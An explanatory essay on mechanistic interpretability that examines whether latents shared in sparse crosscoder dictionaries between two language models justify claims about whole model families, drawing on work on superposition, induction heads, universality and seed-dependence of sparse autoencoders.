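# Whether Features Shared Between Two Models Support Claims About a Whole Model Family

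## What a shared dictionary feature is, and the steps from it to a claim about a family

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by working out what its parts do. Most of their findings concern one network at a time. For example, a team might trace a language model's refusal of dangerous requests to a mechanism inside it. Much of such a finding's value depends on whether the same mechanism operates in other models. Developers keep releasing new models, and if no findings apply to them, researchers have to start again with each one.

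Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of internal directions for two or more networks at once, and many of the entries usually serve all the networks. The networks may consist of common parts, so that a mechanism found in one will also be at work in its relatives, but the dictionary supplies only the first of several steps needed to reach that conclusion.

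### Activations, superposition and circuits

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the layer's activations. Such a list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers read. Any information the model has computed about the text so far must be somewhere in these vectors, but nobody chose what the individual numbers would mean.

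A neuron, a single unit in a layer, usually stands for more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

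The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This works if few of the features are present at any one time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this with very small networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as directions arranged in a pentagon. Those directions overlap, so the presence of one feature looks a little like the presence of its neighbors, but this interference does little harm if features rarely occur together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions, so networks that large can store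 many more features per dimension.

A feature has an effect only as part of a circuit, which Olah and colleagues define as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In one of their examples, an image network builds a car detector from earlier detectors for wheels and windows. They also speculate that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim known as the universality hypothesis. Evidence for shared features is not necessarily evidence for shared circuits, because two networks could connect the same features differently.

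### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the right account, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions drawn from a very long list, and one can try to recover the list from the activations alone. The standard instrument is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. For an input $x$ with activation vector $\mathbf{a}(x)$, it computes

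$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{a}(x) - \mathbf{b}) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}(x) = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The first formula, the encoder, compares the activation vector with a learned pattern $\mathbf{w}_i$, adds an offset $c_i$, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is how strongly dictionary entry $i$ is active on this input. The second formula, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector by adding the decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the active entries, each multiplied by $f_i(x)$, to a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$.

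Training reduces both the squared distance between $\mathbf{a}(x)$ and its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}(x)$ and a penalty on the total strength of all active entries. The penalty makes the reconstruction sparse because it favors using a handful of entries over hundreds. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 entries, or up to 256 times the number of neurons in the layer.

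Each dictionary entry, with its encoder pattern and decoder vector, is a latent. A feature is a property of the input that the large model is supposed to represent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) makes this distinction, treating a feature as a concept on which the model operates and a latent as a learned direction that may or may not encode it. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Many other papers, including the early ones on crosscoders, use "feature" for both, so a "shared feature" in an abstract often means only a shared latent.

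The distinction between latents and features would matter less if latents reliably matched features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) sets out what a match would involve by comparing the true features of the input, and the directions that represent them in the model, with the directions and activations of a learned dictionary. A latent recovers a feature's direction if the two directions are close enough, and it recovers the feature's activation if the two switch on for nearly the same inputs. Nobody can run either test directly on a real language model, because nobody has a list of the true features, and it is not settled that such a list exists. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some basic sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they thought that the recurrence of similar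 latents in different models favored the first view.

The definition of "feature" can also settle in advance whether features recur across models. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred the third, while granting that it was slightly circular. It was sensible for their purposes, but it makes recurrence across large networks part of what a feature is, so nobody can then test whether features recur. Defining a feature only as a property that a given model is supposed to represent leaves that question open.

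### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to several sources of activations. Take two models, A and B. Researchers run the same text through both and record a matched pair of activation vectors, $\mathbf{a}^A(x)$ and $\mathbf{a}^B(x)$, usually from a middle layer of each. The encoder is

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_i^A \cdot \mathbf{a}^A(x) + \mathbf{w}_i^B \cdot \mathbf{a}^B(x) + c_i\big).$$

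Each latent has one pattern for A and another for B. The encoder adds the two comparisons and the offset together, and one number comes out. The decoder then uses this number twice:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}^A(x) = \mathbf{b}^A + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\mathbf{d}_i^A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^B(x) = \mathbf{b}^B + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\mathbf{d}_i^B .$$

Each latent has two decoder vectors, one in A's space and one in B's. The spaces can differ in size. The loss, averaged over the training text, is

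$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{a}^A - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{a}^B - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\big).$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for A and for B. The last is the sparsity penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the lengths of the latent's two decoder vectors. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstructions, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. Because the lengths are added, a latent that helps reconstruct only A can have a decoder vector of zero length for B, which adds nothing to the penalty.

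Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, vary the original method by averaging the two models' contributions instead of summing them, and by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text. Their Llama and Qwen models split text into tokens differently, so they first match stretches of tokens that cover the same words. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extend that matching to four models from four developers.

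The standard crosscoder has a single activation $f_i(x)$ for both models, so it counts a feature as the same in both if it is active on the same inputs, whatever direction it has in each. Lindsey and colleagues describe this criterion for several layers of one model, and contrast it with an earlier approach that counted a feature as the same across layers if it pointed in the same direction. With two models, every latent meets the criterion by definition, because a single activation cannot be active for A and inactive for B. Ognev and colleagues make a related point about dictionaries in which all the models jointly select the active latents. Such models "co-fire by construction", so some of the measured agreement between them comes from the selection. The empirical evidence that a latent is shared is in its decoder vectors, which show whether the one activation helps to reconstruct both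 models' vectors.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B each have activation vectors of two numbers, and consider one latent of their crosscoder on one input, a sentence from a rental contract. All the figures are invented. A's activations contribute 2.3 to the encoder's sum, B's contribute 0.2, and the offset is −0.5, so the latent's activation is 2.0. Its decoder vector for A is (3, 4), with length 5, and its decoder vector for B is (0, 4), with length 4. The latent therefore adds 2 × (3, 4) = (6, 8) to the reconstruction of A and 2 × (0, 4) = (0, 8) to the reconstruction of B. Its sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ × 2 × (5 + 4) = 18$\lambda$.

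The *activation*, 2.0, is the strength of the latent on the sentence. If a researcher collects the texts on which the latent is strongest and all of them are contracts, "contract language" is a reasonable label. But nearly all of the 2.0 came from A, and it would have been the same if A had contributed 2.5 and B nothing. So the activation is no evidence that B alone would have activated the latent. Testing that requires running B's side of the encoder by itself.

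*The relative decoder norm, 0.56.* This is A's share of the total decoder length, 5 / (5 + 4). A value near 0.5 marks a latent as shared, a value near 1 as exclusive to A, and a value near 0 as exclusive to B. Jiralerspong and Bricken use this plain share. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

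$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{5 - 4}{5}\right) = 0.60 .$$

The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 and differ in between, so cut-offs from one paper do not transfer to another. Minder and colleagues count latents from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those from 0 to 0.1 or 0.9 to 1 as exclusive. On their scale, the invented latent is at the edge of the shared range, and one with lengths 5 and 2 would fall in neither group.

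The relative norm measures how much the latent contributes to each reconstruction. It depends on scale, because a model with larger activations will also have longer decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues saw this with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where larger activations in the chat version shifted the whole distribution toward the chat end. A low value is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the training loss alone can shrink a decoder vector to zero. In practice, latents called "exclusive" often just favor one model. In a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 latents that leaned most toward Llama had an average share of 0.89, so about a tenth of their decoder length still belonged to Qwen.

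The cosine of the angle between the two decoder vectors is (3 × 0 + 4 × 4) / (5 × 4) = 0.8. A cosine of 1 would mean the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 would mean they are at right angles. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues read a high cosine as a sign that both models use the latent in a similar way, and a low or negative one as "same features, used differently". The comparison makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and so from its coordinates.

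The cosine makes much less sense for two models trained separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply a reversible linear transformation to a representation of this kind and undo it in the weights that follow, which leaves the same model in different coordinates. Rotating B's space by 90 degrees in this way changes its decoder vector to (−4, 0) and lowers the cosine from 0.8 to −0.6, although B computes exactly what it did before. If the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine is undefined. Even where it is meaningful, it compares only the directions in which the latent appears, not what later layers do with them.

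### From a shared latent to a family

The inference from a crosscoder to a general claim runs through four statements, each stronger than the last.

1. One latent helps to reconstruct the activations of both A and B.
2. The latent stands for the same feature in both models.
3. Both models use that feature in the same computation.
4. Other members of the family do so too.

A relative decoder norm near 0.5 is evidence for the first statement, assuming the overall reconstruction is decent, but it doesn't show what the latent represents. Rental contracts, for example, are formal in tone and full of numbered clauses. If model A represents the formality and model B the numbering, and the training text seldom contains one without the other, a single latent can serve both models quite well. Peng and colleagues note the limiting case, in which two features always occur together in the training data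 and dictionary learning cannot separate them. The way to tell them apart is to measure each model separately on text that has only one of these features, such as a formal letter without numbered clauses.

Models A and B could share a feature but use it differently. A might use a feature for contract language to predict that the next word is "shall", while B might use it to decide whether to add a disclaimer about legal advice. One of them might represent the property without using it. The crosscoder's loss is the same in all these cases because it doesn't measure anything that happens after the layer where researchers recorded the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three stages: splitting a network into components, describing what each component does, and validating the description. A crosscoder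 does the splitting, so evidence about use has to come from other methods, such as steering (adding a latent's direction to a model's activations and watching how the output changes) or circuit tracing.

Researchers rather easily move from matching latents to claims about shared function. Lindsey and colleagues found that most shared latents pointed the same way in a base model and its fine-tuned version, and took this to suggest that the latents represent the same concept and perform the same function. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues were more cautious about differences between models, writing that it remains a challenge to show that the latents reflect how the models process information and not something more superficial in the representations. The same caution seems right for similarities.

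"The same computation" also needs a definition. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond. They might perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Two circuits can match in only some of these ways, and function and interactions probably matter most for a claim about a mechanism. A circuit could sit three layers deeper in one model and still be the same circuit for most purposes, but not if it reaches the same output through different intermediate steps.

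Trott treats each trained model as an instance fixed by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A family is then a population of instances that share some of these and differ in the rest. In practice, "family" is used for at least four populations.

| Sense of "family" | What members have in common | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model and its fine-tuned versions | Architecture, pretraining, inherited weights | Later training | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat |
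| Sizes of one release | General design and training data | Number of parameters | Pythia, 14 million to 410 million parameters |
| Seeds of one recipe | Architecture, size and training data | Random starting point | The nine released seeds of Pythia-160M |
| All models of one architecture | Broad design, such as the transformer | Nearly everything else | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B |

A result about one of these populations can be weak evidence about another. A fine-tuned model begins as a copy of its base, so a latent shared by both may just be inherited from the base. It is decent evidence about other fine-tuned versions of that base, at least if their training was similarly light, but close to no evidence about a model trained from scratch. Two seeds of one recipe learn their features separately, so a feature they share supports a claim about the recipe, though not yet about other sizes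 or other data.

Models can also be related through their training data alone. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two five-layer networks trained on the same text, roughly a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-style stories. One is an ordinary dense network, and the other is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A latent shared by both appears despite the difference in architecture, but it may depend on the text they were trained on. A third network with either architecture, trained on different text, might lack it.

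## The view that common features make findings general

Some researchers expect that a latent shared by two models will often appear across the whole family, because they think networks that learn similar tasks end up with much the same parts. The best-known statement of this idea, called the universality hypothesis, is the last of three claims about neural networks that Olah and colleagues made in 2020. They called the claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly, as the biologist Theodor Schwann had done with three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

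Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace the idea that features recur across models to earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found that many neurons in a network correlate highly with neurons in a retrained version of it. Olah and colleagues wrote that if features and circuits in general recur in this way, researchers could, in the best case, compile a "periodic table of visual features" and find its entries in model after model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these "stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared this to anatomy in a world where no two species had related bodies and biologists studied little besides humans and a few domestic animals. They also considered intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over between models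 and others don't.

Olsson and colleagues quoted this passage when they applied the approach to language models, and credited the earlier work with the argument that universality "plays a critical role in what kind of interpretability makes sense". Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain why universality matters in practice in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Many studies of features and circuits use toy or small models. If their findings are universal, they should transfer to the largest models. Otherwise, each model will need a great deal of separate work for each task.

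A more recent review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), goes further, claiming that without universality the effort to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure" because each network could have its own procedure for every task. That seems too strong. Olah and colleagues thought that research on circuits could continue even if the universality hypothesis were false, and a full explanation of one widely used model would be worth having even if it applied to no other. The field's need for universality is also not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

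### What the argument assumes

The view seems to need three premises, which its holders rarely set out separately. The first is that the task and the data constrain the solution, so networks with similar training develop similar internals. The second is that features are real units of a network, not just a convenient way to describe it. The third is that networks that share units probably connect them in similar ways.

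The oldest evidence that task and data constrain what a network learns comes from image recognition. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). The same four also had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of places, instead of the usual ImageNet. The high-low frequency detectors are perhaps the better evidence, because nobody had predicted them. In hindsight, they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background, so the structure of photographs is a plausible common cause. Still, Olah and colleagues called their evidence "anecdotal" and did not know whether these few low-level visual features were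 typical.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects evidence that similar representations appear in networks with different random starting points, widths, architectures and training objectives, and even across vision and language models. The paper suggests that if the internal structure of networks mostly reflects the structure of their data, studying networks may ultimately mean studying the data.

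Versions of universality differ in how similar they require models' internals to be. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the representations also converge on one form. They judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak version. They find less support for the strong version, because the evidence for it usually relies on measures of overall similarity that recent studies have found fragile. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes an intermediate view, based on experiments with a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m. Features from different seeds match only when one model's activation space is rotated to fit the other's. A crosscoder can accommodate this, since it gives each model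 its own decoder vectors.

The most careful evidence that features are real units comes from studies of single networks. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors detect curves. For example, they tested the neurons on synthetic images and checked that neurons that take input from them detect circles, spirals and other shapes that involve curves. They also used their understanding of the algorithm to set all the weights of a curve-detection circuit by hand, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. This result would be hard to explain if "curve detector" were only a loose description. But almost no latent in a language model's dictionary has met this standard of evidence.

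In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) connect whether a unit is real to whether it recurs across models. They compared five copies of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, each trained from scratch. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in another copy over 5 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly rotating the second copy's layer, which shows how well neurons would match if individual neurons had no special status. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. Late in training, 5.7% of neurons qualified. Setting the universal neurons' output to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed them very little.

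If that result holds up, the recurring units are also the ones that matter. It is lopsided enough to be worth replicating, since it implies that GPT-2 Small could work without most of its neurons. Much of the effect came from the first layer, and more than 90% of the neurons had no close counterpart in the other copies. The usual reply is that features may be spread over many neurons (superposition), so two models can share a feature without sharing any neuron. Rai and colleagues make this point about an earlier study that found only 1–5% of neurons to be universal, and they cite later work with sparse autoencoders that found much more similarity. The argument for generality then depends on shared latents instead of shared neurons, and that requires something like the theory of atomic features that Peng and colleagues propose.

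Olah and colleagues mostly appealed to plausibility when they moved from shared units to shared wiring. Once there are analogous features in several layers, they asked, "wouldn't it be natural for them to connect in the same ways?" They knew that better evidence would involve finding analogous features over several layers of several models and showing that the same pattern of weights forms between them. It would also have to rule out mere correlation, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies are active on many of the same images. Olsson and colleagues report that later work in the same series provided some of this evidence for vision models, finding that the same circuits appear to implement certain families of neurons in different networks.

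Evidence from language models is more mixed. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two code models on two languages. The models had dedicated circuits for largely the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently across layers. This supports the idea that the task constrains what a network represents, but counts against the idea that it determines the structure of the circuits. Two models are too few to tell which difference in their training was responsible. The best-known counterexample to shared circuit structure comes from small networks trained on modular addition, though *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that it does not refute universality.

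### How an induction head works

The induction head is the best example of a feature and a circuit that recur together. It is an attention head, a transformer component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies to the current position. Researchers say the head "attends" to the tokens it copies from.

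Suppose a text contains the name Dursley, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again some sentences later, two heads in different layers together produce the prediction of the next token.

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "urs" it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "D".
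2. In a later layer, the *induction head* computes its keys from this added information. Its key at the first "urs" therefore stands for "the token before this one was D".
3. At the second "D", the induction head's query stands for "D". It matches the key at the first "urs", so the head attends there.
4. The head copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

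The same two heads complete any repeated sequence, including one made of random tokens, so the circuit implements an algorithm rather than a table of common word pairs. It normally needs two layers because a token's key in the first layer can depend only on that token and carries no information about earlier tokens.

Olsson and colleagues tested this account by changing the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which performs the previous-token head's function without a second layer. A normal one-layer model never develops induction heads and gains little from long contexts. With the mixed keys, a one-layer model improved abruptly, as deeper models normally do, and deeper models improved earlier in training than they did without the change.

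Induction heads are useful evidence because researchers know both the features involved and how they are connected. One feature is the identity of the preceding token. The induction head uses it to compute the other, which is roughly the identity of the token that followed the last time the current token appeared. A claim that the circuit recurs in another model is therefore specific enough to check.

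### How far induction heads recur

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every size of ordinary model with more than one layer. They formed abruptly, and in the full-sized models this happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, measured as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and stayed there, regardless of model size.

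The evidence for a common circuit is much stronger in small models than in large ones. In small models made only of attention layers, researchers can read the mechanism from the weights, and removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For the full-sized models, Olsson and colleagues had no such removal experiments and could not yet reverse engineer the heads. They therefore defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's probability. By this definition, an induction head in a 13-billion-parameter model has the same function as one in a two-layer model. They extrapolated that it also has the same wiring, because all their measurements looked alike from the smallest models to the largest.

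The 34 models were also not fully independent of one another. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. They did train some of the small models on a different dataset, containing only books, and got the same result. As further evidence, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported in a comment added to the paper that his group's own two-layer models reliably developed the circuit. When the group replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, the model recovered 99% of the performance it lost without the head. A similar idealized replacement for the induction head recovered about 65%, and 75% once it also covered longer matches, so the simple description leaves out part of what the head does.

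Tom Lieberum found heads that met the behavioral definition of induction heads in GPT-2 and the GPT-Neo models. He suspected that the conditions for their formation depend less on the model than on how useful induction is for predicting a given dataset. If he is right, induction heads are good evidence that task and data constrain the solution. Repetition is common in text, and a model can predict it with little computation by copying what came last time.

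Induction heads are more equivocal as evidence that models share the same wiring. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2. When "D" is followed by "urs" and later appears again, an earlier head attends from the second "D" to the first and copies its position in the text. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there, "urs". The output is the same as with the first mechanism, but the intermediate feature is a position instead of a preceding token. According to an exercise from Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability publication, models with rotary attention can't use this second method, because rotary attention encodes word order without putting positions into the information a head can copy. So even the best example of universality comes in at least two versions, and claims about how induction heads work need to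 specify which architectures they cover.

Evidence from other circuits supports the same conclusion as the evidence from induction heads, but it is less detailed. Rai and colleagues describe a study by Tigges and colleagues in which specialized heads for two simple tasks emerged in models of different sizes after a similar number of training tokens. The tasks were identifying who received a drink in a sentence about two people and completing a range of years with a later date. Rai and colleagues nonetheless call the overall evidence on circuits mixed.

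### The first crosscoder comparison

Researchers found induction heads, a single mechanism, by hand. A crosscoder is meant to compare many of two models' features at once. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 1 million latents on the middle-layer residual streams of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm: base model only, fine-tuned model only, and shared. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so about 99% of the dictionary was shared.

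They then compared the two decoder vectors of each shared latent. Almost all the pairs were highly aligned, and from this they inferred that the latents "do in fact represent the same concept, and perform the same function". For a few thousand latents, the correlation was very low or negative. They had not studied these in depth, but suspected that the fine-tuned model was using a concept from the base model in a new way.

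It is reasonable to infer that aligned features have similar functions in these two models, if we assume that fine-tuning changed the relevant weights very little. Later layers respond to a direction in the residual stream according to their weights, so similar directions and similar weights will produce nearly the same effects. The crosscoder measures only the directions, and Lindsey and colleagues did not intervene on the shared latents to compare their effects. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two models share features, but the similarity of the weights that act on those features is assumed, not tested. That assumption would be much harder to defend for models trained separately from scratch.

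A change in a feature's direction also does not necessarily mean a change in its use. In the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders across the layers of single models and found that the decoder vectors of most latents drift considerably from layer to layer. They suggest that many layers pass a feature on essentially unmodified but along a different axis. Something similar could explain some of the few thousand misaligned latents.

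The experiment suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of a base model's features in place. It cannot show that task and data push separate networks toward the same features, because a fine-tuned model inherits its features from its base model. Lindsey and colleagues also cite a finding by Kissane and colleagues that sparse autoencoders trained only on a base model often work well on its fine-tuned version, which supports the same conclusion without relying on joint training. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to carry a finding from one fine-tuned model to another. But the number of shared latents doesn't measure their importance, and the behaviors people most want to understand in a fine-tuned model, such as refusals, could depend heavily on the 1% that differs.

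Lindsey and colleagues asked readers to treat their work like results presented at a lab meeting. Some exclusive latents made sense, such as base-model latents for conversations at odds with how Claude is trained to behave, but they called these examples cherry-picked and said that most exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They also noted that each move from neurons to sparse autoencoders to crosscoders avoids some inconvenient details of a network but means "moving further away from the ground truth".

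Their other experiment on several models bears more directly on generality because it compared three models of increasing size. They trained a single crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each model, so every latent had a profile of 30 decoder lengths, one per layer, showing where it is present. They summarized these profiles with nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates each profile as a weighted sum of a few basic patterns. When they used four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers. The middle layers split into one pattern for the smallest model and another for the two larger models.

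Lindsey and colleagues took this to suggest that qualitatively new representations emerge in the middle layers as models grow. If so, a mechanism from a small model's early or late layers is more likely to carry over to a large model than one from its middle layers, where researchers usually train crosscoders. The result is quite tentative, since it comes from one run of the method with a number of patterns that the researchers chose, and they had not yet examined the latents behind the split. The two larger models shared their middle-layer pattern, so representations may stabilize again beyond a certain size.

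## The view that a dictionary is one useful decomposition among many

The case for common parts assumes that each network has a definite list of features, which a good enough dictionary would recover. Bricken and colleagues similarly conjectured in 2023 that there is an idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be as large as necessary, and that smaller dictionaries cover roughly the same space more coarsely. If no such list exists, or if current methods don't find it, then whether a feature is shared depends on the dictionary as well as the two models, and another dictionary for the same models may give a different answer.

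Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separates two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent some features as directions, and Smith thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong claim is that everything in a network consists of such features, and finding many directions does little to establish that. Smith later commented that the essay's argument was correct and should have been stated a bit more confidently. A statement like "90% of the features are shared" needs something close to the strong claim, because a percentage requires a complete list of features.

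### Two dictionaries for the same points

Suppose a model's activation vectors have two numbers each and the training text produces only two vectors, (2, 2) and (2, 0). Dictionary 1 has the axes as its decoder vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary 2 has the diagonals, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly, but they use different numbers of latents for each vector.

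| Activation vector | Dictionary 1 (axes) | Dictionary 2 (diagonals) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Two latents, total activation 4 | One latent, total activation 2.83 |
| (2, 0) | One latent, total activation 2 | Two latents, total activation 2.83 |

Let $p$ be the fraction of inputs that produce (2, 2). Dictionary 1 uses $1 + p$ latents on average and Dictionary 2 uses $2 - p$, so the axes are sparser if $p$ is below 0.5 and the diagonals if it is above. The model is the same in both cases, and only the mix of inputs differs.

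The answer also depends on how one measures sparsity. The standard penalty adds up the activations, which gives $2 + 2p$ for the axes and 2.83 for the diagonals, so the axes are sparser only if $p$ is below about 0.41. If $p$ is 0.45, the axes use fewer active latents than the diagonals, but their activations add up to more. A third dictionary, with the horizontal axis and the rising diagonal, would be sparser than both, because each vector would need only one latent.

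Suppose a second model, B, stores only the first of the two numbers, and a researcher trains a crosscoder on both models. With the axes, the first latent is shared and the second is exclusive to A. With the diagonals, B's number is the sum of the two activations divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so each latent has a decoder length of 1 for A and 0.71 for B. A's share of the total length is 0.59 for both latents, and the researcher would probably call both shared. The models therefore share half of one dictionary and all of the other, though both dictionaries reconstruct both models perfectly. Of the two dictionaries, the diagonals have the lower standard crosscoder penalty once $p$ exceeds 0.41, so the fraction of shared latents depends on how often one kind of text appears in the training data.

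### One model, two seeds

Two dictionaries that disagree were easy to construct in the plane. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether real dictionaries for a single model disagree when only the random seed changes. They trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

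Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match the latents in one dictionary to those in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing of two sets, to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired latents. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

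By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Strict matching doesn't seem to explain the limited overlap, since taking each latent's nearest neighbor gave almost the same fraction. Training more dictionaries produced counterparts for more latents, but only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

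Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell which texts activated the latent with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred in more seeds were easier to interpret on average, but a single dictionary evidently misses many interpretable ones.

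The training method had a large effect on how much dictionaries agreed across seeds. An L1 penalty, as in the sparse autoencoder and crosscoder formulas, grows with the total activation. TopK training instead keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input. On GPT-2, dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK dictionaries did, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 dictionaries from different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents, but those dictionaries were smaller and used the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima, since training can settle in a different one each time. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they add that the abrupt cut-off in TopK may make this worse.

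"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports that agreement between dictionaries fell as the dictionaries grew, which counts somewhat against the conjecture that larger dictionaries approach an idealized list of features. The paper concludes that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

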